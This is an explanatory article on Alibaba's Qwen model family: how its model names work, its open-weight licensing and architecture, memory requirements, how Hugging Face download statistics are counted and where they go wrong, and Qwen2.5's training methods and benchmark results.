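# The Qwen model lineup behind its 2025 download lead

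## What Qwen is and how to read its model names

Qwen is a family of AI models that the Qwen Team at Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, has developed since 2023. Most are language models, which read and write text; others also handle images, audio or video. Anyone can download most Qwen models and run them on their own hardware. In January 2026 the team said Qwen downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for such models, had passed 700 million. Alibaba keeps other Qwen models closed and sells access to them through its cloud service. The generations run from the first Qwen of 2023 to Qwen4, whose first model came out in November 2026.

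Qwen is short for Qianwen, which *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) translates as "thousands of prompts". The report suggests pronouncing Qwen as "kwen". The full Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen, which DW's *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival* (2023) translates as "truth from a thousand questions".

### From Tongyi Qianwen to Qwen2

Alibaba introduced Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a few weeks after the Chinese search company Baidu launched its own chatbot. Alibaba's cloud unit ran the service, but its research division, Damo Academy, had produced the model, according to Jiang in *Alibaba unveils ChatGPT alternative Tongyi Qianwen under cloud services*. Nobody outside the company could download the model at this stage. CFOtech Asia's *Alibaba Cloud unveils AI-based language model Tongyi Qianwen*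 describes a beta test for business customers in China, with developers invited to apply for access. Alibaba opened the service to the public on 13 September.

By then it had already given away a smaller version. Fan (2023), in *Alibaba doubles down on LLM race*, reported that Alibaba Cloud released Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat on 3 August 2023, the first time a big Chinese technology company had published a large language model in this way. Researchers and companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users could use both models free of charge. The models were available on Hugging Face and Alibaba's own counterpart, ModelScope (TechNode, *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters*, 2023).

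A 14B model followed in September ("B" stands for billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model). On 1 December Alibaba released Qwen-72B, along with a 1.8B model and an audio model. *Alibaba Cloud Makes More LLMs Available to Support Open-Source Community*, an article on Alibaba's corporate news site Alizila, reported more than 1.5 million downloads since August across the two platforms. Within four months, the downloadable models ranged from one small enough for a phone to one that needed several data-centre processors. The next release, Qwen1.5, filled in the gaps with eight sizes.

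Qwen2 arrived in June 2024 in five sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. The team had increased the training text from 3 trillion to 7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and added data in 27 languages besides English and Chinese. It also moved every size except the largest to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The test scores of these early models are now mainly of historical interest. Qwen-14B still trailed GPT-3.5 in 2023, and Qwen2-72B scored 84.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 2024.

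### Open weights and open source

Alibaba has usually called these releases "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact. It means that anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

Open source in the strict sense comes from ordinary software, where it means access to the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to work on. That form is hard to identify for an AI model, since nobody writes the weights by hand. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the software definition, therefore drew up a separate one, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. To meet it, according to BigDATAwire (2024), a developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a full specification of how the data was processed and filtered. The data itself may stay private.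 The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) objected to that exception in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argued that the training data is what programs a neural network, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense.

Qwen falls short on either view. Alibaba publishes the models' weights, the code to run them, and reports on how it trained them, but not the training data or the full training code. Bai and colleagues list the kinds of text they used (public web documents, encyclopedias, books, code) but did not release the text itself. A user can run a Qwen model, study its parameters and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

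For many purposes, it is enough to fine-tune an existing model on one's own examples. Developers also merge models or compress them, and a model made in any of these ways is a derivative. The original model's licence governs what developers may do with it. Besides Apache 2.0, Alibaba has used a Qwen licence, which allows commercial use with conditions, and a Qwen Research licence, which allows only non-commercial use.

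Download figures also need some care. A download is a request for a model's files that Hugging Face counts, and either a person or a program can make that request.

### Parameters, tokens and training

The parameter count in a model's name is rounded. The Qwen2 announcement lists Qwen2-7B at 7.07 billion parameters in one table and 7.6 billion in another. The dimensions in Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Qwen2 Technical Report*, show that the second figure is correct. The model's 28 layers have about 233 million parameters each, or 6.5 billion in total, and the two matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back add another 1.1 billion.

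A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Its designers build the vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair, until common words and word parts have their own tokens. The word "tokenization", for instance, becomes "token" and "ization". Bai and colleagues started with a vocabulary from OpenAI and added Chinese characters and words, and words from other languages, which brought it to about 152,000 entries. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a token covers three to four characters of English or 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese. The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once. The team trained the first models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and raised this to 32,768 for Qwen2, whose larger models could handle 131,072 with further techniques.

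Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. More text does not always help. Yang and colleagues loosened their quality filter to expand the dataset from 7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens, saw no significant gain, and used the larger set only for the 0.5B model. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

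Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows requests and holds a conversation. For Qwen2, the team first trained the model on instructions paired with good responses. It then used instructions that each had a better and a worse response, and adjusted the model to raise the likelihood of the better one relative to the worse. People ranked some of the responses, and software produced many of the other examples. For mathematics, a model wrote several solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the correct answer became good examples, and those that failed were used as the worse responses. For programming, the team ran the generated code against tests. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation.

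### The architecture, and the difference between dense and MoE

The first two generations share most of their design with Llama, Meta's open-weight family. Both are Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, in which each layer first combines information from earlier tokens (attention) and then processes every token separately in a feed-forward network. Bai and colleagues started from Llama's version and kept its main components: rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's place in the text by rotating the vectors that attention compares; RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable scale with little computation; and SwiGLU, a function used in the feed-forward network. They used a much larger vocabulary and added constant terms to the attention inputs, which help with texts longer than those in training. Qwen2 added grouped-query attention, where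 several attention heads share one set of stored values. Qwen2-7B has 28 heads but four such sets, so it stores a seventh of what it otherwise would for each token of context.

Most early Qwen models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, or MoE, replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If *x* is the vector for the current token, a small gating network *G* scores the experts and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

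p = softmax(G(x))

The layer then runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its probability:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the top *k* experts

Qwen2-57B-A14B has 64 experts of this kind in each layer and picks eight for each token. Another eight, called shared experts, process every token. As a result, each token uses about 14 billion of the model's 57 billion parameters, and these 14 billion are called active parameters. To build the model, the team copied and shuffled the feed-forward networks of Qwen2-7B, cut them into smaller experts, reset half of each expert's parameters to random values, and trained the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

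### Reading the names

With these terms a model's name becomes a short specification. Take Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Qwen2.5" is the generation, in this case the one from September 2024. "7B" is the size, and because only one number appears, the model is dense. "Instruct" means that it has gone through post-training. Without that last word, Qwen2.5-7B is the base model. (In the first generation and in Qwen1.5 the suffix was "Chat".)

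The Qwen3 edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts* sets out a newer naming scheme, which lists a model's generation, size, type and date. Qwen3-30B-A3B belongs to the third generation, which dates from 2025. It is an MoE model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token (the "A3B"). The name gives no type, which from Qwen3 on means that the model is a hybrid. The user can get a direct answer or switch on thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In the name of a later version, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, "Instruct" means that the model only answers directly, and "2507" means July 2025.

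The change of scheme can mislead developers, because a name without a suffix meant a base model in Qwen2.5 but means a finished hybrid model in Qwen3, where base models carry the suffix "Base". A developer who wants a base model to fine-tune would choose Qwen2.5-7B from the older generation but Qwen3-8B-Base from the newer one.

Specialised models carry an extra label before the size. "VL" marks a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and answers in text. "Omni" marks a model that takes text, images, audio and video and answers in text and speech. "Coder", "Math" and "Audio" mark models for programming, mathematics and audio. An ending such as "GPTQ-Int4" or "AWQ" marks a quantized version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

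### How much memory a model needs

The size in the name also gives a quick estimate of how much memory a model needs. A computer has to hold the parameters in memory, preferably the fast memory of a graphics processor (GPU), and the space required is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Qwen models normally come with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Quantization to 4 bits reduces this to half a byte.

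| Size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 GB | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 GB | A recent phone at either precision |
| 7B | 7 × 2 = 14 GB | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 GB | A 24 GB graphics card at 16 bits; an 8 GB card or a good laptop at 4 bits |
| 72B | 72 × 2 = 144 GB | 72 × 0.5 = 36 GB | Two 80 GB data-centre GPUs at 16 bits; one at 4 bits |

Measurements match the rule fairly well. Qwen engineers ran the Qwen2.5 instruct models on Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB each and gave them almost no input. At 16 bits, the 0.5B model used 0.97 GB of memory, the 7B model 14.38 GB and the 72B model 136.20 GB. The last figure is lower than the rule predicts, probably because the engineers used binary gigabytes, which are slightly larger.

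At 4 bits the three models took 0.48, 5.52 and 39.91 GB. The 7B model needs over 50% more memory than the estimate because the usual quantization methods compress the layers but leave the vocabulary tables at 16 bits, and in a 7B model those tables take about 2 GB. The tables take up an even larger share of the smallest models, where going from 16 to 4 bits saved only half the memory instead of three quarters.

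Rounding the parameters reduces accuracy somewhat. In Qwen's *Performance of Quantized Models*, Qwen2-72B-Instruct averages 81.3 on three tests at 16 bits and 81.2 at 4 bits with the GPTQ method, a negligible difference. Qwen2-7B-Instruct drops from 66.9 to 64.1. The larger model loses less accuracy here, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

Long inputs need extra memory because the model stores intermediate values for every token of context. With an input of 30,720 tokens, memory use for the 7B model at 16 bits rose from 14.38 to 19.97 GB, and the 72B model needed a third A100. The figures in the table are therefore minimums.

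For an MoE model, the memory rule applies to total parameters, not active ones, because the next token may go to any expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits, like any other 30B model. Its small active count reduces the computation for each token to roughly that of a 3B model, so it can run at a tolerable speed on a computer with plenty of memory but no powerful GPU.

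## What the 700 million downloads count

The 700 million downloads the Qwen team announced in January 2026 include only those from Hugging Face, according to EHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads*, an article on a website of Alibaba's home city. The team also said that Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in cumulative downloads by October 2025, and that Qwen's downloads in December 2025 exceeded those of the next eight developers combined: Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

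By then Alibaba had released nearly 400 Qwen models, and the total adds up the downloads of the whole family since 2023. It does not measure how many people use Qwen. The list of rivals leaves out Google, whose Gemma models are among the most popular open-weight models on the site.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, called a repository. A large model's weights are split across many files, so counting every file request would count one user many times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the server therefore counts only requests for certain files. For most models this is config.json, a short text file that lists the model's dimensions. Each request for it adds one to the download count, even if the user doesn't download the weights.

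Hugging Face counts a HEAD request as a download, although this type of request retrieves only details about a file, such as its version, and not the file itself. Hugging Face's software library normally sends one when a program loads a model, to check that the copy on the computer is up to date. A program that already has the model can therefore add another download to the count each time it starts.

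GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file for use on personal computers, has its own counting rule, under which each file downloaded counts as one download. A repository often holds several GGUF files of the same model at different levels of quantization, so a user who copies the whole repository adds several downloads.

Hugging Face counts all files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for models contain no such limit. In the company's forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a private, unused model showed about 11 downloads. Hugging Face confirmed that its own hosted service, which runs models for visitors to the site, was raising the count at the time.

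Suppose that a small company writes software that works with language models. It tests the software with Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to load quickly. Whenever a programmer submits a change, a testing service starts six new virtual machines, one for each operating system and software version the company supports. Each machine loads the model from Hugging Face. With 25 changes a day and 20 working days a month, the result is:

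25 × 6 × 20 = 3,000 downloads a month

Download counts don't measure how much people use a model. A company can add to the count without anyone there asking the model a real question. A bank that copies Qwen3-32B once to servers with no internet connection adds one download, even if 10,000 employees use it for a year.

The running totals also contain errors. A developer who recorded them daily saw the all-time count for Qwen3.5-4B fall from 19.7 million to 18.0 million within five days in June 2026. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by about 10% in the same period. Replying to the developer's post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), Hugging Face said this was a known issue and its team was working on it. Outside researchers usually estimate monthly downloads by subtracting an earlier total from a later one, so errors in the totals also affect their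 estimates.

### The count in the ATOM Report

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of model families. Its two authors are researchers at Interconnects AI, which publishes analyses of open models. The report tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, including models that take images as well as text if they output text. It leaves out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers, mainly for search), on the grounds that small specialised models can dominate download statistics while having little effect on the technology.

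Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for six developers, including Alibaba and Meta, from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since July 2025, their own program has recorded the totals of all public models every day. They cleaned the older data with an outlier filter, which flags days with implausibly many downloads. The filter's limit usually depends on the spread of the middle half of a model's days. If that middle half falls between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads, the spread is 4,000, and with their chosen factor of 2.5, the limit is 14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 24,000. From August 2025 on, they added new downloads without filtering.

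| Period | Qwen | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, September 2025 | 325.4 million | Llama: 323.7 million |
| December 2025 alone | 87.5 million | Eight rivals together: 61.3 million |
| February 2026 alone | 153.6 million | Eight rivals together: 71.2 million |
| Cumulative, March 2026 | 942.1 million | Llama: 476.0 million |

Lambert and Brand date their cumulative figures to the first of the month, so Qwen had passed Llama by the end of August 2025. The margin was only 0.5%, so a small error in either total could move the date by several weeks. The Qwen team's wording, "by October", allows for a somewhat later date.

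The same data make the announced 700 million plausible. If the March total covers downloads through the end of February, subtracting February's downloads leaves 788.5 million at the start of February. If January had about as many downloads as December, the total at the start of the year was about 701 million.

The December comparison covers the same eight developers that the Qwen team named, so the team probably relied on this data. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's Interconnects, had also covered the comparison. Qwen had 26.2 million more downloads than the eight developers combined. If the list had included Google's language models, they would have needed more than 26.2 million downloads in December to overturn the claim.

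A bigger weakness is that the method changed in the summer of 2025. Downloads from September 2025 onward, which were not filtered for suspicious spikes, make up about two thirds of Qwen's March total but only one third of Llama's. The unfiltered data could therefore overstate Qwen's lead. But the lead would disappear only if about three quarters of Qwen's 616.7 million downloads from that period were spurious and none of Llama's were.

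Other methods give quite different totals. Using another collection of Hugging Face data, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for just the Qwen2.5 models with up to 7B parameters. That exceeds the Qwen team's figure for the entire family since 2023. They also counted more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which is more than Lambert and Brand found for all Llama models up to March 2026. Qwen leads in both counts, by a similar ratio for 2025, but their totals are not comparable with each other.

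### Errors in both directions

Automated tests and bots inflate the count, and Lambert and Brand note that the effect is strongest for small models. Developers choose these for testing because they load quickly and cost little to run. A small model with a new architecture may attract extra traffic, since developers can use it to check that their software will work with larger models of the same design. Qwen's many small models account for much of its lead, so this inflation probably favours Qwen over developers that release only large models. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are a newer source of automated requests. Their traffic on the site is growing, according to Hugging Face's *agent usage*.

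A few repositories can also greatly affect a family's total. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of those on the site, received 49.6% of downloads. If large automated systems rely on one of these models, its family rises in the rankings.

Other errors lower the count. Companies and cloud services often keep their own copies of a model, as the bank in the example does. The count also excludes downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope, which probably lowers Qwen's total more than Llama's, because the platform serves mainly Chinese developers.

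Anyone can also upload a quantized or otherwise modified Qwen model to their own Hugging Face account, and a count by account then credits the uploader with its downloads. This has become common. According to Hugging Face's spring report, the share of downloads going to independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models.

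The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) tried to correct for such copies by tracing each model back to the original it was built from. By its count, 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026 went to copies on other accounts, versus 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI. The site publishes machine-written articles, so its figures need more caution than those of Lambert and Brand. If its figures are roughly right, counting by account substantially understates Qwen's downloads and understates Mistral's even more.

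Lambert and Brand also try to remove the advantage of small models. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here *D* is the number of downloads model *m* has had *t* days after release. *C₁₀* is the tenth-highest download count at that age among models in its size class *b*. A score above 1 means the model is above this threshold.

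Qwen's newer models also do well on this measure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, scored 8.75 after 60 days. In the 100B to 250B class, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 7.38 after seven days and 6.71 after 60. Qwen's popularity therefore doesn't come only from test traffic to tiny models. American models in this class scored higher, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 19.19 after seven days and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at 10.96 after 60.

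Hugging Face describes download counts as "useful but imperfect" in its guide for researchers. Lambert and Brand accept most of these objections, but say that all the other usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends and a similar distribution.

### Downloads and use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models run by other companies, offers a good test of that answer. It records the tokens each model processes, so a model that someone loads but never uses does not count. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand the figures for the ten most used open models of each month.

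The broad trend matches the downloads. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, shortly before Qwen overtook Llama in downloads. The data cover only ten models a month, so zero means that no Llama model made the list, though people may still have used Llama.

The distribution among developers looks very different. DeepSeek accounted for 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025 and still led in January 2026, with 31.1%. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, came second with 27.2%, thanks to a single model released in December. Qwen led in neither month, although it had more than five times DeepSeek's 128.2 million cumulative downloads. Lambert and Brand acknowledge DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter, but that lead weakens their claim that the distributions are similar.

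In July 2026, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Chinese developers had made the six most popular models on OpenRouter. The article names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba.

Part of the difference arises because the figures include only the top ten models each month. This excludes more of Qwen's usage than DeepSeek's, because Qwen's users are spread over many models while DeepSeek's are concentrated on a few large ones.

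OpenRouter's customers also differ from the people who download models. The service is most useful for models that are too large to run on one's own computer. Someone who runs a 4B Qwen model on a laptop doesn't need it, and a company that runs its own fine-tuned Qwen on its own servers doesn't either. OpenRouter's data therefore miss much of the use that people download models for. They are good evidence that Llama declined and Chinese models rose, but they can't confirm the size of Qwen's lead. Downloads, in turn, don't show that Qwen models process more text than DeepSeek's.

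### The totals for 2026

Hugging Face published its summer report on open models on 14 August 2026. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a reprint of a China Daily article, quotes the report's totals for the year so far: about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, nearly five times Google's 418 million, and 227 million for Meta. Google had moved ahead of Meta, which makes Google's absence from the January list of rivals more noticeable.

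华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, gives the period as the first seven months of the year. Qwen therefore averaged about 292 million downloads a month, almost twice what Lambert and Brand counted for February. Growth probably explains part of the difference, and a wider selection of models may explain some too, since Alibaba also publishes embedding models and image generators, which Lambert and Brand exclude.

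At the same time, Alibaba said that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, but press reports disagreed about what that number covered. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that the models had accumulated them "in the past six months". Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, gave the same period and attributed the figure to Hugging Face. The China Daily article describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, also separates Alibaba's 3 billion from the 2.045 billion that Hugging Face counted for 2026.

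The cumulative reading fits the other figures much better. Qwen had about 700 million downloads on Hugging Face at the start of the year, and adding 2.045 billion gives about 2.75 billion. That leaves about 250 million for ModelScope and other platforms. The sum is rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same models.

If all 3 billion downloads had come in six months, at least 955 million would have had to come from platforms other than Hugging Face. Qwen's total since 2023 would then have been at least 3.7 billion, and Alibaba would have been very unlikely to announce a smaller number. The six-month claim is almost certainly a mistake. Hugging Face also cannot be the source of a total that includes other platforms.

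The Stochastic Parrot's count for September 2026 suggests that Qwen's lead continued to grow. It puts Qwen at 51% of downloads among the language models it tracks, up from 29% a year earlier and 7% in July 2024. Meta's share was below 5%, and its downloads had fallen 19% in a year while the total for all developers grew to 2.8 times its earlier level. These percentages imply about 450 million Qwen downloads in 30 days. Excluding the copies on other accounts, the figure is about 280 million, close to the monthly average in Hugging Face's summer figures.

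Hugging Face (2026) followed with a fall report on 30 November. According to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, released by Alibaba in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise in popularity of any model on the site. Users must log in to like a model, so ordinary test pipelines do not inflate this number, but a like does not prove that anyone uses the model. The report also covers new American competitors, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 2.44 million downloads, and Meta's Apache-licensed Muse-Glimmer-30B, with 1.25 million.

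## Qwen2.5: seven text models released in September 2024

Alibaba Cloud released Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024 at Apsara, its annual conference in Hangzhou, three months after Qwen2 (Alibaba, 2024). The new generation had seven dense text models, each in a base and an instruct version. Alibaba also published quantized copies and separate models for programming and mathematics, bringing the total to more than 100. Alibaba Cloud wrote that the release "might be the largest opensource release in history".

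### The seven sizes

The layer counts and context windows below come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Size | Layers | Context window (tokens) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 32,768 | Phones and other small devices |
| 1.5B | 28 | 32,768 | Phones and other small devices |
| 3B | 36 | 32,768 | Mobile applications |
| 7B | 28 | 131,072 | General use on one graphics card |
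| 14B | 48 | 131,072 | Production use on limited hardware |
| 32B | 64 | 131,072 | Production use |
| 72B | 80 | 131,072 | Best quality, on servers |

The team didn't state a purpose for the 7B model, so that entry is inferred from the model's memory needs. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B, but each layer is wider, with 28 attention heads instead of 16.

Qwen2 had no dense model between 7B and 72B. A developer who found the 7B model too weak had to move to one ten times as large, or to the 57B MoE model, which needs almost as much memory. Qwen2.5 filled this gap with 14B and 32B models and also added a 3B. The Qwen team said its research found strong interest in 10B to 30B models for production and 3B models for mobile apps. At 4 bits, a 32B model takes about 16 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card, while a 72B model does not. Qwen had released 14B and 32B models before Qwen2,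 but its closest earlier model to the 3B was a 4B in Qwen1.5.

Qwen2 included an open MoE model, but Alibaba offered Qwen2.5's two MoE models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, only through its cloud service. It released all the open sizes under Apache 2.0 except the 3B and 72B.

All seven models use Qwen2's architecture and share one vocabulary. The three smallest use the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and back, which saves about 136 million parameters in the 0.5B model.

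The Qwen team trained the models on sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of the run and 32,768 tokens at the end. For the longer sequences, it slowed the rotation in the rotary position embeddings, which helps attention reach distant tokens. Two techniques extend the context window fourfold when the model is in use. YARN rescales the rotations, and Dual Chunk Attention divides the text into chunks, so that the model doesn't have to handle distances between tokens that were absent from training.

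The stretched window works much better in the larger models. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts, the 72B instruct model scored 88.4 at 128,000 tokens, while the 7B scored only 55.1. Without the two techniques, they scored 67.0 and 31.4. So the 7B model accepts 131,072 tokens but doesn't handle that length reliably.

### How the training data grew to 18 trillion tokens

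The team had learned from Qwen2 that adding poor-quality text does not help. For Qwen2.5, it increased the pretraining data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens and used its existing models to control the data's quality.

Qwen2 instruct models scored candidate texts on several aspects of quality, and the team kept those that scored higher. A language model can assess whether a page explains something useful, which is hard to do with simple rules such as a limit on repeated lines. Qwen2 could also do this in more languages than its predecessors.

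The same models sorted the texts by subject. Shopping, social media and entertainment pages make up a large share of the web, and many are repetitive or machine-generated. The team used less of this material and more from technology, science and academic research. For example, if shopping pages made up 30% of the collected text and scientific pages 3%, keeping a third of the shopping pages and using every scientific page twice would change the ratio from 10:1 to 10:6.

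Some of the text was synthetic, generated by Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a 72B mathematics model to cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The team used reward models, which score the quality of a text, to help discard the weaker results. It also added the training data of its specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. Small models probably gained a good deal from the synthetic text, because a 0.5B model trained on a 72B model's output partly learns to imitate the larger model.

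The team did not publish the proportion of synthetic text or an experiment separating the effect of more data from that of better data, so outsiders can't tell which of these steps contributed most.

### How the team chose the training settings

Engineers have to choose some settings before a long training run. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update of its parameters, and the learning rate determines how large each update is. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high, while a rate that is too low slows learning and wastes computation. Training a 72B model dozens of times to find the best values would cost far too much.

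The team instead trained many smaller models with different settings. The dense ones had between 44 million and 14 billion parameters, and the datasets ranged from 0.8 billion to 600 billion tokens. For each combination of model size *N* and data size *D*, the team looked for the best learning rate and batch size, and then fitted formulas to the results. Formulas of this kind, called scaling laws, usually take the form of a power law:

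μ = c · Nᵃ · Dᵇ

Here μ is the best learning rate, and the experiments determine the constants *c*, *a* and *b*. As an invented example, suppose the best rate is 0.004 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.002 for one with 1 billion, trained on the same data. Each tenfold increase in size halves the rate, so the formula predicts 0.001 for a model with 10 billion parameters.

Earlier researchers had mainly used scaling laws to decide how large a model to train with a given amount of computation. The Qwen team also used them to design its MoE models, predicting which combinations of total and active parameters would match the dense 14B and 72B models. The method involves a fair amount of extrapolation, since the 72B model is about five times the size of the largest dense test model and the 18-trillion-token training dataset is 30 times the size of the largest test dataset.

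### From base model to instruct model

Post-training began, as for Qwen2, with requests paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The team assembled more than a million examples and went through them twice. It had to produce most of them by machine, and the methods differed by skill:

- For long answers, the team took long texts from the pretraining data and had a model write a request that each text would answer. This helped to raise the maximum length of a response from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000.
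- For precise instructions, a model wrote both the instruction and a program to check it. If the instruction asks for exactly three paragraphs, the program counts them, and the team keeps only the responses that pass.
- For programming, the examples covered nearly 40 languages, and the team again ran the code against tests.

Several automatic judges then reviewed the responses, and the team kept only those in which none of them found a fault.

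Reinforcement learning followed in two stages. The first was offline, meaning that the team prepared all the training material beforehand. It concentrated on mathematics, programming, logic and precise instructions, where software can check an answer. As with Qwen2, the team paired responses that passed the checks with responses that failed. It collected about 150,000 pairs and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this quantity for each pair:

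L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

In this formula, *y⁺* is the good response and *y⁻* the bad one. π is the probability that the model now gives a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and L is 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the good response and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.386. With β at 0.1, L falls to 0.626. Training lowers L by widening the gap between the two responses' probabilities, compared with where it started.

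The second stage was online: the model wrote new responses during training and learned from their scores. This suits qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness. The team first trained a reward model on pairs of responses that people or software had ranked for truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias. It then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. For each request, the model writes eight responses, the reward model gives each a score *r*, and the algorithm compares each score with the group:

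Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If four responses score 3 and four score 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The better four get an advantage *A* of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the first four more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight have the same score, the model learns nothing from that request, so the team gave priority to requests whose responses varied most in score.

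The team also found that a reward model that scored higher on the standard tests did not necessarily train a better language model, and that tuning a reward model for one test could lower its scores on others.

### The scores developers saw in late 2024

The main rivals among open-weight models were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. The table shows the Qwen team's results, in percent, for the instruct models. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice exam, MATH contains competition problems, MultiPL-E tests programming in several languages, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that software can check.

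| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH | MultiPL-E | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.7 | 65.9 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.7 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3 | 75.5 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.1 | 44.3 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.0 | 83.1 | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.5 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.1 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 84.1 |
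| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 86.0 |

Qwen2.5 was furthest ahead in mathematics and programming. The 72B model beat Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than five times its size, on seven of the team's 13 tests, so a company could get similar results from two data-centre GPUs, while Llama 3.1 405B needed a cluster or heavy quantization. The 32B model, less than half the size of the 72B, scored nearly as well on most tests.

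The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B followed instructions less well than Llama 3.1 8B and trailed Gemma 2 9B on seven of nine multilingual tests. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8 on MATH, against 20.5 for Llama 3 8B, but slightly trailed both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on HellaSwag and Winogrande, two tests of common sense.

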